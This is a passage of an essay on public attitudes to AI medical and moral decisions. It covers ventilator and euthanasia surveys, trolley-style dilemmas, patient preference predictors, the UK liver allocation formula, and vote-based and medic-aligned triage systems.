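These results seem to conflict with Bigman and Gray's survey about the injured child, in which most people wanted the doctor to decide with a recommendation from the computer. But that computer's advice added to the doctor's judgement, whereas the AI in Andy's story replaces a senior physician, so the patient loses an experienced human's opinion. People might not object to an AI that gave a third opinion after two doctors had agreed.

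### A patient who asks to die

Nobody in the story knows what Andy would have wanted. Laakasuo and colleagues therefore gave 830 people a different story, about an elderly, terminally ill patient who is fully conscious, cannot breathe properly and repeatedly asks to die. A doctor called Roger, or a robot called Roger-X, then does one of four things: never starts the respirator, removes it, gives a pain treatment that also causes death, or deeply sedates the patient to end his life.

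In the abstract, Laakasuo and colleagues say that the gap disappeared for active euthanasia, in which they include both lethal injection and the removal of a respirator at the patient's request. The University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025) also gives lethal injection as an example. In the detailed results, however, only the removal of the respirator showed no significant gap. For lethal sedation the gap was more than 0.44 points and statistically significant. Across all four cases the robot scored 0.43 points lower (0.24 to 0.62).

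Even that exception is doubtful. The estimate for removing the respirator was 0.29 points in the human's favour, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could be zero or nearly as large as in Andy's case. The gap also did not differ reliably between the four cases. Patients' requests may well make people more willing to accept a machine's decision, but researchers would need to tell the same story with and without the request to show this.

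### Doubts about the machine's judgement

People may think that a robot is more likely to be wrong about Andy. In another experiment with 1,089 people, the doctor and the robot were each described either as praised by colleagues for their precision or as repeatedly making mistakes. When both were competent, the human scored only 0.15 points higher for switching off the ventilator, a difference that could easily be chance.

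Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people want to play it safe when they are unsure of the prognosis. Switching off the ventilator of someone who would have woken seems much worse than keeping someone alive who never will. To apply the threshold rule for the pump here, let *p* be the probability that Andy will never wake, *B* the good of ending treatment that can't help him, and *H* the harm of ending his life if he would have woken. If *H* is 50 times *B*, a doctor should switch off the ventilator only if *p* is above 50/51, or about 98%. Someone who puts *p* at 99% when a human doctor gives the prognosis, and at 95% when a robot does, should approve of the human's decision to switch it off and reject the robot's.

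But when the doctors were competent, the gap appeared in the other decision instead. For leaving the ventilator on, the competent robot scored 0.47 points lower than the competent human (0.24 to 0.71), although the earlier experiments had found no such difference. Perhaps people thought that a precise machine should have recognised a hopeless case, but allowed a good human doctor to hope. Laakasuo and colleagues had not predicted this result, and none of the hypotheses they registered in advance held up consistently, so they describe all eight experiments as exploratory.

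The last experiment tested whether people dislike machines whose decisions are hard to explain. All 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that switched off the ventilator. In some versions, it used a method that is easy to explain, such as a decision tree, and briefly described it. In others, it used a method such as a deep neural network and said why its predictions were hard to explain. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but the explainable AI's approval score was only 0.21 points higher (0.05 to 0.36). The experiment had no human doctor for comparison, so it can't show how much of the original gap comes from a lack of explanation.

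The story also gave the AI's past accuracy, which varied from 77% to 97%. Each extra percentage point raised approval by about 0.02, so approval rose by only about 0.4 points across the whole range. If errors are equally common in both directions, an AI with 77% accuracy would be wrong about roughly 23 of every 100 patients it classified as hopeless, and one with 97% accuracy would be wrong about 3. Such a large reduction in wrongful deaths should affect approval more than that. Bigman and Gray's participants similarly took little notice of a success rate when they had nothing to compare it with.

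### One miner or four

The trolley problem removes the uncertainty in Andy's prognosis by stipulating the outcome of each choice. In the philosophers' version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Consequentialists usually favour diverting it, while a deontologist may hold that it is wrong to kill an uninvolved person, even to save five others.

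Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, set the rail-switch problem in a coal mine. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering and is about to hit a wall. Diverting the train would save them but kill a miner on the side rail. Participants learned what the repairman or robot did, said whether it was morally wrong, and rated how much blame he or it deserved, from 0 to 100.

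| Decision | Called the human's decision wrong | Called the robot's decision wrong | Blame for the human | Blame for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverts the train | 49% | 13% | 60 | 40 |
| Does not divert it | 15% | 30% | 12 | 29 |

People were much more willing to let a robot sacrifice one miner to save four than to let a human do it, and they condemned the robot more often for doing nothing. This suggests that they expected the robot to save the most lives, but expected a human to hesitate before killing.

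In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle then changed the role of the single miner's death. In the earlier story, his death is mainly a side effect, because the four would survive even if the side rail were empty. In the new one, the train slows down because it hits him, so his death is the means of saving the others. Many deontologists think using a person this way is worse than causing a death as a side effect.

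Of the 199 participants, 36% called diverting the train wrong and 16% called not diverting it wrong. Average blame was 41.6 for diverting and 21.5 for doing nothing. Neither wrongness judgments nor blame differed between the human and the robot.

Scheutz and Malle are cautious about the obvious conclusion that people let a robot cause a death as a side effect but not use someone as a means. Some readers may already have understood the earlier story as using the miner as a means. The emphasis in the new version that the four "can be saved" and "would survive" could make diverting the train more attractive. Using a person as a means should also have made people condemn the human more, but fewer called his action wrong than in the earlier experiment.

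The answers also depended on whether participants judged the robot or the human first. When they read about the robot first, 33% called its diversion wrong, compared with 24% after judging a human who made the same choice. The order had a larger effect on judgments of the human. When participants read about the repairman first, 14% condemned him for doing nothing, compared with 35% after judging a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that doing nothing may look like "passive machine behavior" once people have a robot in mind. However, each of these percentages comes from only about 50 people.

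### What happened when researchers repeated the experiment

Malle, Scheutz and two other researchers ran three more experiments with almost 2,000 people for *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). They added drawings of the decision-maker, who was a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI. None of the three experiments reproduced the large difference in what people called wrong.

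A difference in blame did appear in the first. Participants gave the man 47.9 points of blame for diverting the train and 27.8 for not diverting it. For the mechanical robot, the scores were 24.0 and 31.4. Their judgments of the humanoid robot and the AI were closer to their judgments of the man. But the difference disappeared when the story said that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of "switch the train onto the side rail".

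The second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the difference. In the third, participants who read the story without pictures again blamed the human far more for acting (53.0) than for not acting (22.3), and blamed the robot equally (26.4) either way. This result is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance which way the difference will go, and the result with pictures fell just short of significance. Malle and Scheutz acknowledge that the effect is small. Many participants also refused to treat a machine as something they could blame, often giving it a score of zero.

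Other researchers have found differences in both directions. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues in which people found it less permissible for an AI than for a human to divert the trolley, and blamed the AI more. There was no such gap in the footbridge version, in which someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop the trolley. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated pushing as more wrong than diverting (62.6 against 51.2), but whether the agent was a human or an AI did not reliably change that pattern. By contrast, Chu and Liu found in 2023 that people more often thought that a robot should sacrifice someone as a means of saving others than that a human should.

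*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports the most recent large test, which gave the mine story to 1,002 US adults in August 2025. It found that 71.1% thought it permissible for the repairman to divert the train, and the same share thought it permissible for the robot. Slightly more thought that the robot *should* divert it (78.7% against 73.1% for the repairman), but this difference could be chance. Chen and Xie add that Malle and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025, after thirteen studies, that people expect humans and robots to follow much the same norms in these dilemmas but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing.

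Chen and Xie also told some participants that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Among them, the share who thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train fell to 61.8%. The share who thought the engineers should program it to do so was 65.3%, 13 points lower than the share who said the robot should divert the train when programmers weren't mentioned. Chen and Xie suggest that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which people may judge more strictly than a decision in an emergency. Mentioning engineers may instead have reminded participants that a company had delegated the decision to a machine.

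Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the repairman, robot or engineers should choose it anyway. They may have thought that every option was wrong and that killing one miner was the least bad. A single rating of whether a machine's decision is acceptable can easily miss this view.

### The car that would sacrifice its passenger

A driverless car can face a similar choice, but the person judging that choice might be riding in the car. According to *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, several studies suggest that people want driverless cars and human drivers to make similar choices in fatal accidents, though that is a separate question from which car people would buy.

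In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in *Science* on six surveys of Americans, with 1,928 participants in total. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants generally wanted others to buy cars that save the most lives, but preferred a car for themselves that would protect its passengers. They also disliked a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

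Each preference makes sense from a different position. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Before the eleven people know who will be in the car, each has a 10 in 11 chance of dying if it protects the passenger and a 1 in 11 chance if it saves the most lives, so all of them should want it to save the most lives. But someone buying a car expects to be the passenger, who is safer in a car that protects the passenger. If everyone buys that kind of car, more people die.

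Most of the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed accepted that the car's decision would be right but did not want to ride in a car that would make it. The researchers therefore warned that a law could do harm even if its rule was right. If driverless cars would prevent many ordinary accidents, a law that put buyers off could lead to more deaths than it prevented in these rare dilemmas. In the later Moral Machine survey, millions of people worldwide answered questions about which lives such cars should save.

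### Do people expect machines to preserve life?

The ventilator experiments suggest the hypothesis that people expect machines to preserve life, and so accept a machine that keeps Andy alive but not one that lets him die. In the rail case, this expectation could mean that the robot should leave the switch alone because machines must never cause a death, or that it should divert the train because machines must save as many lives as possible.

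Sea-rescue scenarios also test whether people want machines to save the most lives. In *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023), Sundvall and colleagues reported eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which a rescuer could save either two people who had caused an accident or one innocent victim. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent victim than for saving the other two, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes the two culpable people as drunk and reports that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

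| Finding | Machines must never cause a death | Machines must save the most lives |
|---|---|---|
| A robot loses approval for switching off Andy's ventilator, but not for leaving it on | Fits | Fits |
| A robot loses approval for lethal sedation at a patient's request | Fits | Fits |
| A competent robot loses approval for leaving the ventilator on | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Fewer people condemn a robot than a human for diverting the train (2015) | Does not fit | Fits |
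| People judge the human and the robot alike (Scheutz and Malle; Chen and Xie) | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| An AI's diversion seems less permissible than a human's (PsyPost) | Fits | Does not fit |
| People prefer a robot that saves one innocent person over two culpable ones | No clear prediction | Does not fit |

Neither version fits well. Laakasuo and colleagues' combined analysis of their own experiments also supports the hypothesis less than Andy's story alone does. When an AI was involved, leaving the patient on life support scored 0.08 standard deviations above average and switching it off scored 0.08 below. When only humans were involved, switching it off scored 0.24 above average. The most distinctive result is therefore the extra approval people gave human doctors for letting the patient die. People only slightly preferred machines that keep patients alive.

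Doubt about machines' judgement explains more of the findings. Nobody can be certain that Andy will never wake, so it matters whether people trust whoever gives the prognosis. Readers of the mine story know what will happen, so they have less reason to treat the human and the robot differently. Such doubt would explain why the gap shrinks when the robot is competent and why the best recent tests of the rail switch find no gap. It doesn't explain why people blamed a competent robot for leaving the ventilator on, or why they minded which victims a robot rescued. Laakasuo and colleagues admit that no existing theory can predict which decisions people will judge differently when a machine makes them.

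### Predicting what the patient would have wanted

People might accept the decision about Andy more readily if they knew what he wanted. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 1995 Canadian survey about withdrawing treatment from patients who were unlikely to recover. When the patient could no longer decide, 88% of respondents approved if the patient had left instructions, and 76% approved if only the family asked. Many patients leave no instructions, so doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen, which medical ethicists call substituted judgement.

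Relatives are often wrong about what treatment a patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their chosen or likely representatives tried to guess their answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want.

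*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a more personal version called CareDecider. Its engineers would turn past decisions about care into numbers that represent the patient's condition, the treatment on offer and whether the patient accepted it. A learning algorithm would use these numbers to estimate how much the patient values different outcomes, and could generate further questions where its estimates were uncertain. A doctor would then enter the present case, such as a coma with little chance of recovery, and the choice between tube feeding and a natural death. The program would estimate which the patient would prefer.

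Here is an invented example. Let *r* be the chance of recovery, and suppose one patient's past choices fit the formula

probability of accepting treatment = 1 / (1 + e^−(6*r* − 2)).

She would probably accept treatment with a 50% chance of recovery (a 73% probability), but probably not with a 5% chance (15%). Another patient, who wants to live almost whatever happens, might have +1 in place of −2. At the same 5% chance of recovery, the program would estimate his probability of accepting at 79%. It could then correctly give opposite recommendations for two patients with identical scans.

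In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed going further by training a language model on a patient's own writing, medical records and earlier choices. They argued that this was technically feasible, but did not test such a predictor on patients. The figure of 68% leaves room for improvement, but it isn't evidence of how well a personal predictor would do.

Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 patients like Andy would refuse further treatment and 20 would want it. A program that always recommends switching off the ventilator is right 80% of the time, more often than relatives in the review, though it uses no information about any patient. It would also end the lives of all 20 who wanted to continue. Another program correctly identifies 15 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80, so it is right only 75% of the time. If ending a life against the patient's wishes is four times as bad as prolonging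 one, this less accurate program is better, because its mistakes add up to 40 units of harm (5 × 4 + 20) and the first program's add up to 80 (20 × 4).

It is also hard to know what counts as a correct prediction. Nobody can ask Andy, so researchers have to compare predictions with what people say about imagined illnesses. Healthy people often expect life with a serious disability to be worse than disabled people find it, and a message written at 25 may be a poor guide to what its author wants at 60. Written instructions have the same problem, but their author at least meant them to guide treatment, unlike someone who joked to a friend about pulling the plug.

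Some philosophers object even to accurate predictors. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of evidence about what a particular patient wants. Knowing that most women of her age and religion would refuse treatment may justify betting that she would too, but it seems a poor reason to let her die. A predictor trained on her own choices partly avoids this objection. Relatives also rely on generalisations, and may assume that the patient wants what they would want.

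A related objection is that respecting autonomy means letting patients decide, rather than giving them what they would have chosen. Even if a program correctly predicts that a conscious patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon still has to ask her. This is a good reason never to substitute a prediction for a conscious patient's answer. The objection is weaker in Andy's case because he can't decide anything. Someone has to choose for him, and a choice that matches his values respects him more than one that ignores them.

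A language model might also present its own default values as the patient's. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study of clinical language models, found that they differ in which values they favour by default and in how much they respond to patients' stated preferences. The study did not test whether the models could predict those preferences. But if a patient has written little about illness, a model that favours prolonging life might attribute that preference to the patient. Developers could check a model's predictions against known choices of the patient that were withheld from it. They could also have it answer "don't know" when there is too little evidence.

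Hospitals also have their own interests. Laakasuo and colleagues quote the developers of a program that predicts which patients will die. The developers say it could help hospitals make the best use of their resources and give doctors and families an extra opinion in euthanasia cases. A family might reasonably wonder whether such a program recommends death because the patient would want it or because the hospital bed is expensive. Testing the program independently and keeping cost information out of it would help.

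Most supporters of predictors want them to advise relatives and doctors, not to switch off ventilators. A daughter could then still explain that her father changed his mind after his brother's illness. The advice may also relieve her of some guilt, though she could find it harder to disagree with a program that is supposed to predict her father's wishes better than she can. Responses to Andy's story suggest that some people will still object, since approval fell even when a human made the final decision on an AI's recommendation. But that AI gave a prognosis, and people might feel differently about one that had learned what Andy valued.

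Patients could settle part of the dispute themselves. Doctors could ask them, while they are well, whether they want a predictor at all, what it may read, and whether to follow it or a particular relative if the two disagree. Some people would rather have their husband or wife decide, even wrongly, than leave the choice to a program. Others would want to spare their family the decision. If Andy had answered those questions before his accident, his doctors would know whether to consult a program, even if he had never said what he wanted done about a ventilator.

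## Triage machines that copy the judgement of people who disagree

A program that predicts what Andy would have wanted works from one person's values. That approach doesn't work when two unconscious patients need the hospital pump's only dose, since both presumably want to live. Choosing between them requires a judgement about who should get it, and people who agree on every medical fact still disagree about that.

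### One dose and two patients

Suppose patient A would live another 50 years if she survived, and the dose raises her chance of surviving from 50% to 80%. Patient B would live another 10 years if he survived, and the dose raises his chance from 10% to 60%.

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 0.3 lives gained | 0.5 lives gained | B |
| Save the most years of life | 0.3 × 50 = 15 years gained | 0.5 × 10 = 5 years gained | A |
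| Help whoever is worse off without it | 50% chance without it | 10% chance without it | B |
| Draw lots | Equal chance | Equal chance | Either |

On average the lottery saves 0.4 lives or 10 years of life, less than the better choice by either measure. Its supporters think an equal chance is worth the loss. The philosopher John Taurek wrote in 1977 that he would toss a coin even between saving one stranger and saving five, because none of the five stands to lose more than the one.

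Matt Turek manages a research programme on triage at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He describes difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists (DARPA, 2023). Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no correct answer, and many people who argue about A and B think the other side is mistaken. But a programmer can't look up the answer and check the machine's decision against it.

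The Andersons would keep machines out of cases like this, but in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues point out that not acting is also a moral decision. The expected number of survivors is 0.6 if the pump keeps the dose, 0.9 if A gets it and 1.1 if B does, so giving it to either is better than withholding it.

### Four ways to give a machine moral judgement

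Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 48 designs for ethical machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist tried to classify the designs by their underlying moral theory, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four of the papers. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found no consensus on which theory suits a given field, which technique suits a given theory, or how to tell whether the result works.

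In the oldest approach, designers program a theory into the machine as rules or values, and the machine works out which action they favour. Nallur describes a robot that Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield built to obey the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Every few seconds, its software predicts the outcome of the robot's plan. It gives a large negative score to harm to a human, and smaller ones to disobedience and damage to the robot. The priorities are easy to inspect, but Nallur warns that one typing error could reverse them. Rules can also fail to settle a choice. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so the robot would break it whether it gave the dose to A or to B.

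Instead of choosing a moral theory, designers can collect people's verdicts on many cases and train a program to predict them. The program can learn considerations that nobody has put into words, but it also learns people's prejudices and mistakes. If 60 of 100 doctors would treat patient B and 40 would treat patient A, a program trained to predict as many verdicts as possible will always choose B, and its answer won't show that the doctors were split.

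Other designers combine moral theory with people's judgements. The Andersons' program for cases where patients refuse medicine took its duties from a theory and learned how to weigh them from ethicists' answers. HERA, a project that Nallur also describes, represents several moral theories as logical formulas and checks an action against each of them. It could show a nurse that two theories disagree about A and B. But people must first list the possible actions and their consequences, and they still have to decide which theory to follow.

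Finally, designers can rely on a large language model's general training, which uses an enormous amount of human writing and people's ratings of the model's answers. The model can respond to a case that no programmer foresaw, and give reasons. But nobody chose how it should weigh A's 50 years against B's greater need, and its answer may depend on how someone words the question.

The bioethicist Larry Churchill (2026), in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*, doubts that better reasoning would be enough for any of these machines. He thinks ethics also requires emotion, imagination, memory and habit, which together let a person notice that a situation raises a moral problem. A triage program might compare patients A and B well but fail to notice a third patient whom nobody has connected to a monitor. Churchill doesn't rule out that AI could develop such a sensibility, but he sees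 no reason to expect it to develop only the better parts of human nature.

### The UK's formula for donated livers

The best-known triage formula now in use shows how a theory can change when it is turned into software. In 2018 the UK's transplant service began matching donated livers to patients nationwide. The two aims stated in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* are to gain more years of life from the livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Patients A and B show that these aims can conflict.

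NHS Blood and Transplant defines the transplant benefit score as

benefit = M2 − M1,

where M2 is the patient's expected survival over the next five years with the liver on offer, and M1 is their expected survival over the same five years on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If the patient or the surgeon declines, the liver goes to the next person on the list.

The UK has delegated the ranking of liver transplant patients to a formula, but not the final decision to operate. Doctors can turn down a liver for their own patient, though they cannot move her up the ranking. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues retell the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that the formula's score existed. She learned that no doctor could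 override it and that she had no right of appeal.

The five-year limit causes the trouble. When it is applied to the pump, A's gain drops from 15 years to 1.5 (0.3 × 5) and B's from 5 to 2.5 (0.5 × 5), so the dose goes to B. A would come first only if the limit were longer than about 17 years. The formula is meant to save the most years of life, but it selects the patient with the smaller full gain because it counts only the first five years.

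Something similar happens to real patients. Researchers ran the formula on about 1,800 people assessed in Edinburgh. The older and younger patients in this group had equally severe liver disease.

| Age | Median expected survival without a transplant | Median expected survival with one | Median benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 49 | 861 days | 1,573 days | 706 |
| 60 and over | 263 days | 1,599 days | 1,317 |

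The maximum is five years, or 1,826 days, and both groups come close to it after a transplant. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant and, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, hardly measures the benefit of having one. In practice the formula is closer to helping whoever is worse off than to saving the most years of life.

The developers chose five years because they had no records covering a longer period. A patient group had warned them in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate how much younger people stood to gain. Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist, later told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285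 by other routes. Those figures refute Trivedi's claim if he meant it literally, but judging whether young patients are treated fairly also requires knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

The formula also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, probably because its developers had modelled the two groups from separate data. For about three years, it rarely allocated livers to people with cancer. The developers revised it in 2022.

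The latest official figures make it less clear than its supporters suggest that the scheme saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which it did better than the old system. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme began, between 10% and 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied by year from 6% to 12%. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. It is hard to say what the formula itself achieved, because the pandemic disrupted some of those years and the move from regional to national matching happened at the same time as the new score.

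In April 2025, seven patient charities asked the transplant service to consider years of life beyond the first five, to review the weight the formula gives to age, and to count patients' quality of life while they wait (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). One patient who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The charities want poor quality of life on the waiting list to move a patient up, unlike the more common practice of adjusting years of life for their quality, which Narayanan and colleagues criticise because it gives disabled people lower priority. The review committee has since issued its recommendations. In its response, *NLOS*, PSC Support, which represents people with a disease of the bile ducts, strongly agreed that the scheme has to change.

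Narayanan and colleagues argue that prediction introduces utilitarian ethics without an open decision to adopt it, because years of life are easy to calculate and no committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. That fairly describes how the score came about, but software doesn't force anyone to be utilitarian, since a lottery is as easy to program as a sum. The same scheme sets aside a tenth of the livers, chosen at random, for patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whose suffering the usual measures of liver disease miss. People chose both rules, since NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) names its Liver Advisory Group as the policy's author.

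A medical ethics blog from the BMJ makes the more hopeful point that algorithms require people to state their values and how much weight each gets. But the five-year limit was stated openly from the start, and its effect on the young still took years to become widely known. Besides publishing a formula, somebody has to test it on different kinds of patients to see who loses out.

### Asking the public

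Experts can agree on a rule and still overlook its effects, so designers might ask the public to judge the cases directly. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable car accident, such as saving the passengers or the pedestrians. By 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues had collected nearly 40 million decisions. Across the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

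Awad and colleagues found three broad groups of countries that differed in the strength of these preferences. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" group, which included Japan and many Islamic countries, and strongest in a "Southern" group, which was mostly Latin American. The Southern group also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in countries with more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the greater number. A pump that followed local opinion might therefore favour patient A more in Colombia than in Japan, even if the patients' bodies and prospects were the same in both countries.

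Awad has said that the survey was meant to describe people's preferences, not to set rules for machines. But he and several colleagues also published a proposal, led by Ritesh Noothigattu, to automate ethical decisions by vote. Their program learns a model of each voter's preferences from that person's choices in the survey, then combines these models into one for the whole group. When a new dilemma arises, the program works out which option the group would choose without holding another vote, since a car may have only half a second to act.

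Combining preferences can fail even when every voter is consistent. Imagine three equally large groups who rank the options for the pump:

- People in one group want the most years of life and dislike leaving a medical decision to chance, so they rank A first, then B, then the lottery.
- Another group wants to save the most lives and ranks B first, then the lottery, then A.
- The remaining voters want equal chances above all but would otherwise favour the young, so they rank the lottery first, then A, then B.

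Two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to the lottery, and two-thirds prefer the lottery to A. Whatever the pump does, most voters would have preferred something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Voting rules can still select a winner, but different rules select different winners, so the choice of rule may determine which patient is chosen.

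LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, makes the more basic objection that researchers who use the Moral Machine as a benchmark treat survey answers as if they were moral facts. A benchmark is a set of questions for testing a program, with a way to score the answers. A benchmark for recognising photographs works because a photograph of a cat really does show a cat. With the Moral Machine, researchers score a program by how closely it matches the average vote, so a high score means that the program agrees with the people who played the game. Those people needed internet access, and their opinions may change.

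LaCroix also thinks this rests on a misunderstanding of what dilemmas are for. Philosophers construct them to find out which features of a case matter, not which way a machine would steer. When Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, she compared a tram driver who steers towards one man instead of five with a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop a riot that would kill five. The puzzle is why most people approve only of the driver when the numbers are the same.

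Agreement with a survey doesn't make a decision justified. Votes may still help predict whether people will accept a decision, as long as nobody confuses acceptance with justification. Dilemmas can also test some things about a program when the right answer isn't known. For example, if a program gives the dose to A when A's name comes first and to B when B's name comes first, it is faulty regardless of which patient ought to be saved.

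### Kidneys and public votes

Rachel Freedman and colleagues gave votes a smaller role in a study of kidney exchange, first published in 2018. Many patients have a relative who would donate a kidney but is not a match. Two such pairs can swap, with each donor giving to the other donor's relative. Software looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants and often finds several that are equally good.

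The researchers first asked people online which facts about a patient should count. They then described patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (skin cancer in remission or no other serious problem), and asked which of two should get the kidney. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the answers into a weight *w* for each type of patient, such that

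share of people who choose patient *i* over patient *j* = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

If 80% of voters choose the younger patient over the older one, the younger patient gets four times the weight. The software still maximizes the number of transplants and uses the weights only to break ties. In simulations, the types of patient whom voters liked least received fewer kidneys than before, but the total number of transplants did not fall.

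This design avoids the worst risk of government by survey, because votes can't reduce the number of transplants. It handles disagreement less well. If only 55% of people prefer the younger patient, her weight is 1.22 times the older patient's, and the software picks her in every tie where everything else is equal. A lottery with the weights as odds would give the older patient a 45% chance and the minority some influence.

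Voters' answers are also less settled than a table of weights suggests. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people the same kidney questions on different days, and found that they changed their answers to the harder ones roughly 10% to 18% of the time. Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about such choices for a 2025 study and found that they differed in their methods of deciding as well as their weights, and that some changed their minds as they talked. Quartz's *How AI changed organ donation in the US* (2023) suggests that AI may one day weigh the moral factors in transplants, but that humans first have to agree on what those factors are.

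Recent work focuses more on voters' reasons. Two people may both choose the younger patient, one because the patient has longer to live and the other because the patient drinks less. A program that learns only from their choices can't tell these two people apart, though they would disagree if the younger patient drank more. *Position* (2026) calls for practical methods that make AI mirror human reasoning. Its survey asks people to imagine that they are using an AI to allocate kidneys because the hospital is short of staff. They can modify the AI's reasoning in only some versions of the survey.

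### Copying one medic at a time

In DARPA's In the Moment programme, researchers measure how one person makes hard triage decisions and then adjust an AI to decide the same way, instead of looking for a common answer. The aim is trust, which Turek (2024) defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how they measure a medic. They present a series of invented emergencies, each with a forced choice that brings out one attribute. A medic who cares most about the number of survivors may treat several people with moderate wounds, while another goes straight to the worst casualty. The researchers turn the answers into a probability distribution, because people don't choose the same way every time. They then compare the medic's distribution *P*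 with the AI's distribution *Q* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = *H*(*M*) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)],

where *M* is the average of the two distributions and *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. With entropy in bits, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

To take a simplified case, suppose a medic saves the greater number in 80% of cases. An AI that does so in 20% of cases has a divergence of 0.28 from her, and one that always does so has a divergence of 0.11. To reach 0, the AI must also decide against saving the greater number in 20% of cases. That makes sense if the medic had good reasons for her exceptions and the AI makes the same exceptions. But an AI could match her percentages and make its exceptions for the wrong patients.

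Engineers can adjust the AI in several ways. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) simply tells a language model what to value. One instruction is not to let personal relationships, group membership or social status influence its decisions. Another allows it to break a rule when following the rule would lead to a worse result. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a more controlled method, in which the language model only scores each option on each attribute. A separate calculation then chooses the option that best fits the medic's profile, so an engineer can see whether a strange decision came from a bad score or an unusual profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) applies a similar method to moral questions outside medicine.

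The adjustment can reverse a decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unadjusted model treats the thief first, but a model set to value moral desert starts with the other person, on the grounds that he has more "moral merit".

Researchers needed several attempts to show that people trust an AI more when it resembles them. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between resemblance and trust in a study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. They then added injury scores to make the trade-offs clearer and showed participants the options that the AI had rejected. This time people trusted the AI more if it shared their attitude to saving the most lives, but not if it shared their attitude to patients' future quality of life. A link for quality of life appeared only after the researchers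 changed their scoring method and reanalysed the same data. That is weaker evidence than a new experiment, because researchers who try a second method after a disappointing result are more likely to find something by chance.

The latest results come from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They tested 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, on four attributes:

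- how much a patient's own responsibility for the situation counts against him
- how far the medic favours people from his own unit
- how much he protects himself from danger
- whether he stays with a patient or searches for others.

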